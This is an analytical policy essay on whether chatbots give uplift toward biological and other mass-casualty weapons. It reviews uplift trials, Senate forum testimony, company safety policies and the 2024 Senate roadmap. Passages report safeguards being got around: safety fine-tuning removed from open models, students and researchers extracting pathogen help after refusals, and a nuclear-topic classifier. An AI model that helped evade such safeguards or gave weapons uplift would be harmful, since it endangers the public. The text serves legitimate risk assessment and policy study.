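Eight weeks after the session, OpenAI published a larger comparison, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Its researchers recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. They randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Everyone completed five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and graders marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

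GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. The model saved no time, and OpenAI called the effect "at most a mild uplift".

None of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI tested five measures on five tasks in two groups, which makes 50 comparisons. Two or three of those would probably look significant by luck alone, so the correction sets a stricter standard for each one. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if tested alone. It also pointed out that this kind of statistics guards against false alarms, while in a warning system a missed danger may do more harm.

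The trial can't show that GPT-4 helps experts more than beginners, because the experts used a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the beginners, who were students, used the ordinary one, which sometimes refused. Participants in both groups also worked alone for about three hours, whereas RAND's teams had weeks, and they wrote their answers on paper.

Some of the trial's findings support what Zuckerberg had said in September. OpenAI's researchers found more dangerous material online than they expected, and concluded that limited laboratory access and expertise were more likely obstacles than a lack of information.

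The evidence from that winter was also less independent than it seems. Gryphon wrote OpenAI's tasks and marking scheme and supplied the main grader, and Casagrande was a co-author. The same company had red-teamed Claude and worked on the RAND experiment. If its specialists misjudged which knowledge matters to an attacker, all three pieces of evidence could contain the same mistake.

### Novices in a laboratory

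Sceptics had a stronger objection than the lack of statistical power, and a test on paper cannot settle it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet weapons programmes, told Semafor that a model could not replace the hands-on knowledge gained in a laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the test that Casagrande had said was missing. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They had no protocols and no teacher, and the models ran without the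 filters that normally block dangerous biology.

The models gave no measurable uplift on the main endpoint, which was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that they had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. They had planned the trial for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them.

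Other measures tended to favour the participants with models. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent succeeded with a model and 55.3 per cent without, a difference just short of significance, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers added a statistical analysis that pooled the tasks. It estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, a small harm, to 2.62, a large benefit.

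Casagrande's firmer forecast, that the next year's models would stop making errors that spoil a multi-step project, did not come true on time. The models in this trial, which began more than a year and a half after he wrote, still frequently recommended the wrong genetic sequences and reagents. His more cautious forecast, that models able to aid misuse "might" be available in 2024, is harder to test. The trial gives it little support with respect to novices, and it did not test experts.

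Better models will help novices who failed because they followed bad advice, but won't do much for those who lacked manual skill. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the volunteers' transcripts and found in November 2026 that the models had often given incorrect advice, so missing hands-on skill was not the only barrier. They also showed that models' advice became more accurate from mid-2025 into 2026. Jia, Bostock and Mak, also at the biosecurity group SecureBio, had argued in October in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of its internet-only volunteers learned to grow cells unaided. But very few completed the whole sequence, and no one in the trial had to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

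Better advice does not always lead to success in the lab. The trial's volunteers rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching.

### Tests on a computer

Results look quite different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The paper's headline claim is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4, which is still large. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which novices with models did no better than those without.

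The models' own scores have risen too. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested leading models on tasks that need both biology and software skills, and found that they matched or exceeded human experts. In the same study, a model wrote a procedure for joining pieces of DNA and ran it on a laboratory robot. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents could begin to operate biological design tools, which might open those tools to people with less training.

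Benchmarks like these measure what a model can do when a researcher sets the question. They are easy to repeat, so they are a good way to track change from one model to the next, as Gryphon did with its 10,000 attempts. However, they don't measure what a person would achieve with the model. Robots and agents make this limitation less important because they take over some of the steps at which a novice would fail.

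### What the developers reported

Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025, a week before the laboratory trial began, OpenAI warned that its next generation of models could significantly increase the risk of biological weapons development, even by people with no scientific background. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 in May with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training develop such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July, but said it had no definitive evidence of such help.

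These announcements don't prove that Casagrande's forecast came true, even about a year late. "We cannot rule it out" means that a company's tests weren't enough to exclude the possibility. Opus 4 was among the models used by the trial's volunteers, nearly all of whom failed to complete the core tasks. A company has good reason to adopt safeguards before anyone has proved uplift, so its decision to adopt them doesn't prove that today's models provide it.

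Developers have evidence that outsiders lack, including records of how people use their models and versions of them without safeguards. They also choose the tests, write the safety policies that set the thresholds, and decide what to publish.

Usage records are another kind of evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article. Some had found ways around the restrictions after Claude blocked their first requests. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the cases don't establish harmful intent. They do show that trained people want this kind of help, and none of the trials measured how much it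 improves a trained person's laboratory work.

The same article quoted Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, who said that in the hands of such groups AI amplifies existing expertise. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, was less worried about current chatbots. In a New York Times analysis that the Greek news site enikos.gr summarised, he called their net effect on biosecurity risk "relatively limited" and saw more danger in future models built specifically for biological research.

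## How the December session's participants disagreed about the weapons risk

Casagrande was one of seventeen speakers at the doomsday session, and most of the others had not come to talk about biology. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, mentioned weapons in one sentence near the start. He asked two separate questions: whether people could use AI to create "a deadly novel pathogen" more easily, and whether AI might surpass even the smartest humans.

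Schumer also asked everyone to stop comparing AI to fire and electricity, or to nuclear power and bioweapons. He said that in most of its uses AI was more dangerous than electricity but less dangerous than nuclear power or bioengineering. Participants could still discuss weapons that someone might make with AI's help, because his request was only about metaphors, and they did. Miller's list of the morning's ten topics includes "nuclear and bioweapons." Several written statements, prepared before the session, contain the comparisons Schumer asked participants to avoid.

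Schumer and Young led the first hour, on risks, and Rounds and Heinrich led the second, on solutions. The participants included researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, university computer scientists, two biosecurity specialists, investors, the heads of a robotics company and a voice-security company, a union official and several policy advocates. Schumer began by giving each of them thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", slang for the probabilities that artificial general intelligence (AGI) turns out disastrously or well. AGI means AI that matches people at most mental work.

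Asking for the chance that AGI would end humanity was a poor way to find out about weapons, because someone can put that chance at zero and still think that a chatbot makes an attack killing thousands more likely. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Miller that several people did say zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the answer. Russell refused to give a number because the outcome depends on what people decide to do. Schumer went on to ask whether AGI was achievable and whether it should be the biggest concern, according to *"Group of Four" Senators Convene AI Forums with Focus on IP* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump.

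### What Anthropic and OpenAI offered

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, wrote twice in his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023) that existing systems did not pose "an imminent concern". Reuters reported that Amodei had told senators in July that AI could not yet help build a biological weapon and had called this a "medium-term" risk. The two positions are compatible, but Amodei had given a period of two to three years and described his company's test findings, while Kaplan gave neither a date nor a result, although Gryphon had red-teamed Anthropic's chatbot on this subject.

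Kaplan presented Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company had published in September 2023 to deal with catastrophic risks. He gave the example of terrorists or governments using a model to create bioweapons. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models with more dangerous capabilities are assigned higher levels, which require stricter standards for security and release. If the models improve faster than the safeguards, the company has to pause training until the safeguards catch up. Kaplan hoped that other developers would copy the scheme and that it would serve as a prototype for regulation.

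In the first version of Anthropic's policy, a model reached level three if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic rated its models at the time as level two. The policy already set a baseline for comparison, but Anthropic would choose the test and judge the result.

OpenAI was less far along. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, Mądry (2023) described a Preparedness Framework that his team was still writing. It would track four kinds of catastrophic risk (personalised persuasion, cybersecurity, CBRN threats and models acting autonomously) and set thresholds at which OpenAI would have to change how it developed or released a model. Mądry wanted to move the argument about catastrophe from hypothetical scenarios to measurement.

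Mądry also defended "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing progressively stronger models and learning from the misuse it observes. This works reasonably well for spam or fraud, where cases are common and the first ones do limited harm. It works badly for biological weapons, because the first case could be catastrophic and someone planning an attack is likely to ask questions that look like a student's. For weapons, the useful part of his plan was testing before release.

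### Proof of safety before release

Yoshua Bengio, who had warned senators about open-weight models in July, did not want to leave these decisions to companies. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) proposed that anyone building a potentially catastrophic system should have to show that it was safe before fully training it and again before deploying it. He compared this with drug approval, where the manufacturer has the burden of proof. Governments would register the largest models and be able to stop their development or switch them off.

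Most of Bengio's statement is about losing control of AI, but he also gave a clear weapons example, a system that could design a lethal and highly transmissible virus. He said such a system would be very dangerous "even if it struggled with other tasks". He proposed using the computing power spent on training to decide which systems need close control, because the most capable ones need a lot of it. That test could miss the system in his example, because a specialised biological design tool can need far less. Biden's executive order had dealt with this by setting a much lower threshold for such models, and a licensing scheme for dangerous AI would need something similar.

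*Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) put the same burden on developers and cited nuclear power, aviation and medicines as precedents. Russell gave weapons more prominence than Bengio did, placing biosecurity first on his list of new risks. As evidence, he noted that researchers had easily repurposed an AI system for drug discovery to propose thousands of highly toxic compounds. He also described an exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got detailed advice on pathogens from chatbots despite their safeguards.

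These findings concern different tools. The drug-discovery system produced candidate chemicals that a trained chemist would still have to make and test, while the chatbots gave explanations to students. Russell cited no comparison between the chatbots and a search engine, and the drug-discovery system would need to be compared instead with what a chemist could design without AI.

Russell gave examples of behaviours that should get a system removed from the market at once, including self-replication, breaking into other computers, divulging classified information and defaming real people. He did not include helping with biological weapons. The ban on divulging classified information could cover some nuclear weapon designs, but most dangerous biology is in published journals. He may have chosen behaviours that a regulator can define precisely. A rule against being too helpful about microbiology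 would be much harder to write, because the same answer can help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker.

Malo Bourgon (2023) was the most pessimistic and wrote the least about weapons in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*. He ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. He thought human extinction was the most likely result of building such AI before solving that problem, though he agreed with Kaplan that present systems posed no existential threat. He referred only to "malicious or incautious actors" and did not mention biological, chemical or nuclear misuse.

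Even so, Bourgon's interim proposal would have done more about weapons than most of the others. Companies would test for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the Commerce Department's new AI Safety Institute, which could stop a system that posed an unacceptable risk to national security. He also wanted licences for the most advanced models and a registry of AI chips. He argued that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's would not be enough, because they were too new and the money to be made from stronger models gave companies an almost irresistible reason to carry on.

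### Titus and the missing baseline

In *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus* (2023), Titus asked the Senate to slow down. Apart from Casagrande, he was the only speaker whose statement was mainly about biological weapons. He had worked on AI and biology for years, including as the Defense Department's first principal director for biotechnology. By the time of the forum he was a researcher at the University of Southern California and served with Senator Young on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), an advisory body created by Congress.

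Titus had talked to many people who were red-teaming chatbots for biological risks, and all the assessments he had seen found that the models could pull together information useful to an attacker. Each time, he asked how much of that information was already on the internet and how much the model added to existing risk. As far as he knew, nobody had made that comparison. Casagrande, who was at the same session, had an early result from one, the RAND exercise, but RAND had not published it. Titus's criticism fairly applied to almost everything senators had heard, starting with Harris's demonstration in September.

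Titus proposed measuring how easily a person could find a chatbot's information on the open internet, how well AI systems could generate completely new biological sequences rather than improve existing ones, and whether AI-generated sequences evaded synthesis screening more easily than sequences an expert had engineered. Only the first measurement is about chatbots. He wanted Congress to regulate chatbots and biological design tools separately because they create risk in different ways.

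This separation is probably the most useful thing anyone wrote for the session about regulating weapons risk, because chatbots and biological design tools need different rules. Requiring a chatbot to refuse dangerous questions does nothing about a protein-design model that doesn't converse. Checking who may use a model would be practical for a design tool used by a few thousand biologists, but not for a chatbot with a hundred million users.

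Titus's proposal for "violet teaming" is less convincing. He wanted red teams to include economists, ethicists, doctors, drug developers and patients, who could explain the downsides of a restriction. That is sensible for a broad law, but the participants disagreed about whether a chatbot's advice would work, and none of those people can judge that. A larger panel also takes longer to report.

The evidence Titus would accept also poses a problem. He gave the example of a model that generates a pathogen with a trait new to nature, "as validated with experimental models". To confirm this in a laboratory, researchers might have to make the pathogen people fear. Governments would rightly forbid most such experiments, so evidence about the worst outcomes will always be indirect, from harmless substitutes or computer tests.

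### Doubts about catastrophe

Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher who now invests in AI companies, was the only sceptic to discuss bioweapons at any length. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), he pointed out that ChatGPT will give sound advice on how to win an Olympic medal, but winning one is still very hard. Likewise, he argued, an attacker with a chatbot's suggestions would still have to do the laboratory work and experiments and get through the many steps of making and spreading a weapon. Most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to think this would be hard even with AI.

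That is a good reply to anyone who equates a chatbot's answer with a weapon. It doesn't show that uplift is zero, because a task can become easier and still be very difficult. Ng suggested examining this by listing the steps an attack requires, estimating the probability of each, and multiplying the probabilities. He did not apply the method to bioweapons, but invented numbers can illustrate it.

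Suppose 1,000 people a year want to carry out an attack. One in 10 can get the knowledge, one in 100 of those can do the laboratory work, and one in 100 of those can manage everything else. The expected number of attacks is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 a year, which is one a century. If a chatbot raises the share who can get the knowledge from one in 10 to one in two, the expected number rises to 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. A chatbot that helps only with knowledge can't raise the rate above one attack every ten years, because that share can't exceed 100 per cent.

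Ng and Casagrande could both have been right, because an attack would remain rare and difficult, as Ng expected, even if the risk had gone up several times over. How far the risk can rise depends on how scarce the knowledge was to begin with, which is Titus's question about the baseline.

As an example, Ng estimated the chance of AI going rogue and wiping out humanity within a century. He put the chance of a leading AI system choosing such a goal at under 0.1 per cent, the chance that other systems fail to stop it at under 1 per cent, and the chance that it gains the means at under 1 per cent. Multiplying these limits gives 1 in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical. His figure could be too low, because a system able to pick up such a goal unnoticed might also be good at evading other systems. If the second and third chances were 50 and 20 per cent once the first event had happened,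 the result would be 1 in 10,000, a thousand times higher.

Ng also proposed an early warning sign. He argued that rich drug companies will be using AI to produce many cures cheaply and quickly before a poor terrorist group can use it to make dangerous organisms. The idea is attractive, but the warning would probably come late, because a new drug must be safe and effective and pass years of clinical trials, while a weapon has to meet none of those standards. There would also be no warning if a chatbot helped a novice with a pathogen that scientists already understand, since that help wouldn't lead to a cure.

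In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, accepted that policymakers should prepare for bad outcomes but disliked apocalyptic language. She recalled the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. That fear proved unfounded, but she added that this was no reason to ignore risks. She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would watch for the arrival of AGI and prepare a response.

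Omaar treated the design of deadly pathogens as a danger of "God-like AI", giving a hypothetical case in which someone uses a very advanced system to trick a language model into releasing information. Russell's students had shown by December 2023 that people could get a language model to talk about pathogens without such a system. An institute that watches for AGI could miss a weaker model that gives real help with one dangerous task.

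Janet Haven (2023) objected on different grounds in *Written Statement of Janet Haven*. She directed Data & Society, a research institute that studies how AI affects people's lives, and wanted Congress to begin with harms already happening, such as biased medical treatment and wrongful arrests. She argued that hypothetical threats were "unprovable and unfalsifiable". But she credited testing with revealing that generative AI might help create new poisons and bioweapons, and wanted Congress to make testing mandatory. Her objection therefore applies to claims about uncontrollable superintelligence and not really to claims about weapons, which researchers can test and find false.

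Haven's approach could even have been the quickest way to a weapons rule. A law requiring developers to test for harms in hiring or health care and report the results would have created the offices, staff and reporting duties that a weapons test also needs, though not the biological expertise or access to secret information. Okezue Bell, who led the technology advocacy group Fidutam, also rejected the choice between present and future harms, and did not want senators to limit "doomsday" to bioweapons or all-powerful AI.

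Motives came up repeatedly. Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) noted before the session that some people regarded doomsday talk as a distraction or as a tactic to protect large companies. Ng thought big firms stirred up fear to get rules that would burden newcomers, and that non-profits did so to raise money. Attendees told Miller that the group quickly rejected the theory about big firms. Russell was suspicious of the optimists' motives. These suspicions don't help a senator much, because Anthropic could profit from a licensing rule and also be right about the biological risk.

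Participants said far less about chemical and nuclear weapons than about biological ones. Haven wanted developers to disclose their training data so that they could leave out anything resembling a blueprint for a chemical weapon. Omaar warned that AI able to find a rival's retaliatory weapons could upset nuclear deterrence, since a country that fears losing its arsenal has a reason to strike first. Russell worried that AI systems might gain access to missile systems, and that chatbots might slowly make public opinion more hostile to China and a nuclear war more likely. None of the three offered evidence on whether AI could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

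### The dispute over open-weight models

In September, Harris and Zuckerberg had argued about a demonstration that the public could not check. By December, participants could cite published research. Russell cited a paper whose title says that further training "efficiently undoes" the safety training of Llama 2, and wrote that removing the guardrails from open models was "trivially easy". Bengio put the cost of doing so at a few hundred dollars.

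Bengio wanted a regulator rather than a company's chief executive to decide whether a powerful model could be published, citing misuse by terrorists as one reason. He wrote that governments know where uranium is and should also know where the most advanced models are. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can track where it is. He granted that closed models have dangers too, because one company controlling a very capable system concentrates power. To address this, he proposed several publicly funded non-profit laboratories in different democracies.

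Russell proposed that every copy of an open model should register itself and contain code that lets a regulator switch it off. The scheme would work for law-abiding users, who aren't the government's concern, but it is hard to take seriously as a weapons safeguard. A person who can retrain a model to remove its refusals can also run it with software that ignores the off-switch.

On the other side, *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), by a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, repeated Zuckerberg's point that open code is more secure because many people examine it. Casado complained that people who predicted doom offered little or no data, and he did not mention biological weapons. He also dismissed the worry that nobody can explain how models reach their answers, asserting that the industry had "now solved this problem". He was wrong. Kaplan, whose company worked on that problem, told the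 same senators the same day that it was very difficult. The error matters for weapons because, with the problem unsolved, nobody could inspect a model and certify that it held no dangerous knowledge.

Ng made the better version of the security argument, which is that if AI makes software vulnerabilities easier to find, the defender has the advantage because the defender can fix them. He allowed for an exception when a government with advanced AI attacks a regional bank that has none. Biological attacks look more like the exception, because a software company can send out a fix overnight, but a vaccine takes months at best and has to reach millions of people. Titus would answer that AI can shorten those months, and that restricting it could slow the defence as well as the attack.

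Ng also thought Congress should regulate applications and leave the underlying models alone, as it regulates medical devices and weapons but not the electric motors inside them. He wanted the strictest rules to apply to companies with the most users. That makes sense for disinformation, which does more harm the more people see it. But a biological attack needs only one user, who may be running a downloaded model at home, where there is no application or company to regulate.

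Competition with China complicated the argument for both sides. Casado feared that heavy regulation would give China the lead in AI. In *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum*, the Georgetown University researchers Hannas and Chang (2023), the second of whom spoke at the session, argued that losing the lead was as dangerous as the safety problem. But they also pointed to a Chinese language model built on the architecture of Meta's Llama, so publishing American models helps the competitor Casado wanted to beat. They asked for a government centre to track Chinese AI from public sources, so that Congress would know how much time it had for caution. They did not discuss CBRN weapons.

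### False alarms and missed threats

Much of the disagreement concerns two mistakes that Titus described. Congress could act on a danger that turns out not to exist (a false positive) or fail to act on a real one (a false negative).

| | Acting on a false alarm | Missing a real threat |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Rules restrict AI that would not have helped an attacker | AI helps someone carry out an attack that rules might have prevented |
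| Who is harmed | Patients waiting for drugs, people short of food, smaller companies | Victims of the attack |
| How visible it is | Hardly at all, since nobody can point to the drug that never appeared | Very visible, though AI's part in it may be hard to prove |
| Can Congress undo it? | It can repeal the rule, but not the harm from the delay | No |
| Who feared it most | Titus, Ng, Casado | Bengio, Russell |

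Titus called the false alarm a doomsday scenario that people rarely discuss, in which patients die because a restriction delayed a treatment. He was right that such deaths are real and nobody counts them. But few of the proposals under discussion would have restricted drug research directly. Bengio and Bourgon wrote about the largest general-purpose models, and most drug-discovery tools are smaller.

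The more an attack would cost, the less a rule has to reduce its likelihood to be worth having. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule costs $2 billion a year in delayed research and an attack would cost $1 trillion. The rule is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by more than 0.2 percentage points, or 1 in 500. If an attack would cost ten times as much, 1 in 5,000 is enough. Bengio could therefore favour strict rules while admitting great uncertainty, and Ng, who thought the chances tiny, could oppose them without denying that an attack would be terrible.

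No experiment can measure a change of 1 in 500 in the chance of an attack. The best experiment available is the comparison between a chatbot and the internet that Titus and Casagrande both wanted, with the chatbot's safeguards switched off and both experts and novices taking part. The result would fill in one or two steps of a calculation like Ng's, but someone would still have to guess how many people want to attempt an attack, because no experiment can measure that.

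Titus would learn the most from such a trial, though he never said how much uplift would persuade him to support a rule. Without a number agreed in advance, a senator who disliked the result could always ask for a larger trial. Kaplan and Mądry would use the trial to decide when their companies' stricter safeguards applied.

Bengio has a strong reply, because test results go out of date. When the results of the 2025 laboratory trial of novices came out in 2026, developers had already released stronger models. A regulator that waits for proof will always be judging an outdated model. Putting the requirement on the developer solves this problem, since the model stays unreleased until someone has tested it. But a company can't show that its model is safe for biology without a baseline to compare it with, so Bengio's regulator would still need the measurements that Titus was asking for.

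Ng would accept a positive trial result more readily than a frightening transcript, but he could still say that growing harmless cells is much easier than carrying out an attack. Bourgon would say that the trial addressed the wrong danger, because an AI that escapes human control doesn't need a human attacker. He would be right, which is a good reason for Congress to treat the two subjects separately. Senators could have supported mandatory biological testing without taking any position on extinction.

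### What became of the company policies

The voluntary policies were the only proposals from the session that their backers could carry out without Congress. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, twelve days after the session. The April 2025 revision defined "High" biological and chemical capability as the ability to give a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could give. This is a baseline in Titus's sense. OpenAI put its ChatGPT agent in that category in July 2025.

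The revision also narrowed the priorities Mądry had described to senators, which included all four parts of CBRN. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of subjects for further research, to which its formal thresholds did not apply.

Anthropic first used level three in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, adding filters to block CBRN questions and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Both companies acted as a precaution, accepting the risk of a false alarm. A false alarm would do little harm. The main harm would be that some biologists with legitimate questions were refused answers, and neither company had to withhold its model.

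The promise to pause was the hard one to keep. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its policy to reserve the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in the third version of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause when its safeguards were inadequate and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

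Kaplan had told senators that the policy required that pause. Bourgon had told them that money would make such commitments hard to keep, and he was right. Anthropic's change isn't irrational, because one company's pause does little to reduce the weapons risk if an attacker can get the same help from a rival's model. But that is also the best argument for a rule that binds every developer, since neither company's policy could bind the others.

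### What Schumer took from the morning

In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer listed four points on which he thought everyone could agree. He said that AI was a dual-use technology with immediate and long-term risks, and that competition among open-source developers could help make it safer, provided the leading companies took a more open approach. He also said that guardrails were needed to stop unscrupulous companies from racing to the bottom, and that research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) was key to reducing existential risk, with a role for the federal government.

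None of the points mentions biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Bengio and Russell also seem unlikely to have agreed with the one about open source, given what they had written about publishing powerful models. The points emphasize alignment, which addresses AI that disobeys, but an attacker needs a model to obey, and Bengio had warned that people could redirect even a safe system to misuse.

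Senator Young addressed the weapons question more directly when he spoke to reporters. The Washington Examiner reported him as saying that there were many gradations between doomsday and no doomsday, and that he wanted "a methodology for measuring the different risk levels". Titus, his fellow commissioner, had asked for roughly the same thing.

The four senators of the Senate AI Working Group described the session similarly in their roadmap five months later. They wrote that participants differed substantially in how worried they were about catastrophic risks but agreed on the need for more research, including standard baselines for assessing risk. "Baselines" here could mean what an attacker could do without AI, as Titus used the word, or the thresholds at which a company changes its procedures, which Mądry called "safety baselines".

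## The Senate roadmap's provisions on chemical, biological and nuclear threats

Seven provisions of the Senate AI Working Group's May 2024 roadmap relate to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Three are in a list of spending priorities on page 7, and the other four are in the national security chapter, on pages 18 to 20.

| Provision | Who would have to act | Wording | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
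| NNSA testbeds and tools for evaluating AI models | Congress, then NNSA | "supports funding" | Requested, no figure |
| Assessing and reducing AI-enhanced CBRN threats | Congress, then the Defense, Homeland Security and Energy departments and others | "supports funding" | Requested, no figure |
| AI-assisted chemical and biological synthesis, with safeguards | Congress; no agency named | "supports funding" | Requested, no figure |
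| Stopping AI models from leaking or reconstructing classified information | The director of national intelligence, Defense and Energy, with AI companies | "encourages" them to work together | None |
| AI and bioweapons | Senate committees | "encourages" them "to consider" the advice of two commissions | None |
| Export controls on powerful AI systems | Senate committees | "encourages" them to develop a framework for "when, or if" | None |
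| Classifying powerful AI systems as secret | Senate committees | "encourages" them to develop a framework for "when" | None |

None of the seven provisions would by itself require AI developers to do anything. The four senators also endorsed no bill on weapons, although they backed several specific bills elsewhere in the roadmap, including the CREATE AI Act. The bills they could have chosen included two that Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2023, one on AI's biosecurity risks and the other on gene synthesis.

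The two framework provisions are slightly stronger than the one on bioweapons, because a framework is something a committee could later produce. A committee can satisfy the bioweapons provision by considering a recommendation, without taking any further action.

### Funding without a figure

The roadmap's best-known figure, $32 billion a year, is for non-defence AI research. It comes from NSCAI, which had wanted the government to reach that level by 2026. The page 7 priorities belong to a separate list of twelve for defence, where the senators supported funding "commensurate with the requirements needed to address national security threats" but named no amount. The NNSA item also counts as defence, because the federal budget classifies nuclear weapons work that way even though the Energy Department does it.

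The request also depended on Congress passing an emergency spending bill, because the senators wanted these items in "any emergency appropriations for AI", meaning money voted outside the normal limits on annual spending. *Senate Releases Bipartisan AI Roadmap* (Stimers, Wooten and Serafino, 2024), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, reported that the group's members hoped for several "base hits", or small single-issue bills, before the year ended. That Congress finished on 3 January 2025 without passing emergency money for AI. In March 2025 the next Congress funded the government for the rest of the fiscal year with a stopgap law that mostly kept spending at the previous year's level.

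The page 7 list therefore never led to the kind of appropriation it described. But agencies were already doing much of the listed work, because Biden had ordered it the previous October. His order told the Energy Department to develop "AI model evaluation tools and AI testbeds" as far as its available money allowed. The senators' NNSA item uses nearly the same words, so in effect they were asking Congress to fund work that Biden had already ordered.

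### Testing models for nuclear secrets

NNSA's specialists can question a chatbot about nuclear weapons and compare its answers with what they know from classified work. They can't freely tell the company which answers were right, because confirming a secret discloses it, so they have to report their findings in terms that staff without security clearances are allowed to hear. Gryphon's biological red-teaming of Claude did not have this difficulty to the same degree.

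Anthropic and NNSA began testing Anthropic's models this way in April 2024, a month before the roadmap came out. In August 2025 the company announced a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that it could share with uncleared staff, and the company used it to develop the classifier. Anthropic reported 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary tests.

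A filter that is 96 per cent accurate can still flag mostly harmless conversations when dangerous ones are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people discuss nuclear subjects with a chatbot, that 100 of them are trying to build a weapon, and that the filter is right 96 per cent of the time about both groups. It would flag 96 of the 100, along with nearly 40,000 harmless users, such as students, engineers and patients asking about radiotherapy. About one in 418 of the people flagged would be trying to build a weapon. A filter can be tuned to raise fewer false alarms, but it would then miss more real threats. A company therefore needs people to review the flagged conversations, and a single accuracy figure isn't enough to judge the filter.

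This work also addresses the senators' request on page 18, which encouraged the Director of National Intelligence and the Defense and Energy departments to work with developers to keep models from inadvertently leaking or reconstructing classified information. A model can leak a secret only if the secret was in its training data, so careful handling of data should prevent leaks. A model that reconstructs a secret works it out from public physics, which careful handling of documents can't prevent. Someone has to test the finished model for this, and only people who know the secret can tell whether the model has worked it out.

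In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI that gave NNSA 120 days to develop rapid, systematic tests of whether models add to nuclear and radiological risks. His 2023 order had called for that memorandum, so it would have appeared without the roadmap. In July 2025 the Trump White House's AI Action Plan recommended that the Commerce Department lead evaluations of the most capable models for national security risks, with agencies that have CBRN expertise.

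### The Homeland Security assessment

The second priority was funding to assess and reduce AI-enhanced CBRN threats. Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office had already completed a 24-page assessment in late April 2024, MeriTalk reported, but the public had only a fact sheet until late June. The department published the full text only after apparent suggestions from presidential advisers, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. Near the start of the roadmap, the senators had urged the executive branch to share the results of AI studies with Congress "in a timely fashion". They had good reason to ask, because the government's main study of the threat was still not public when they published the roadmap.

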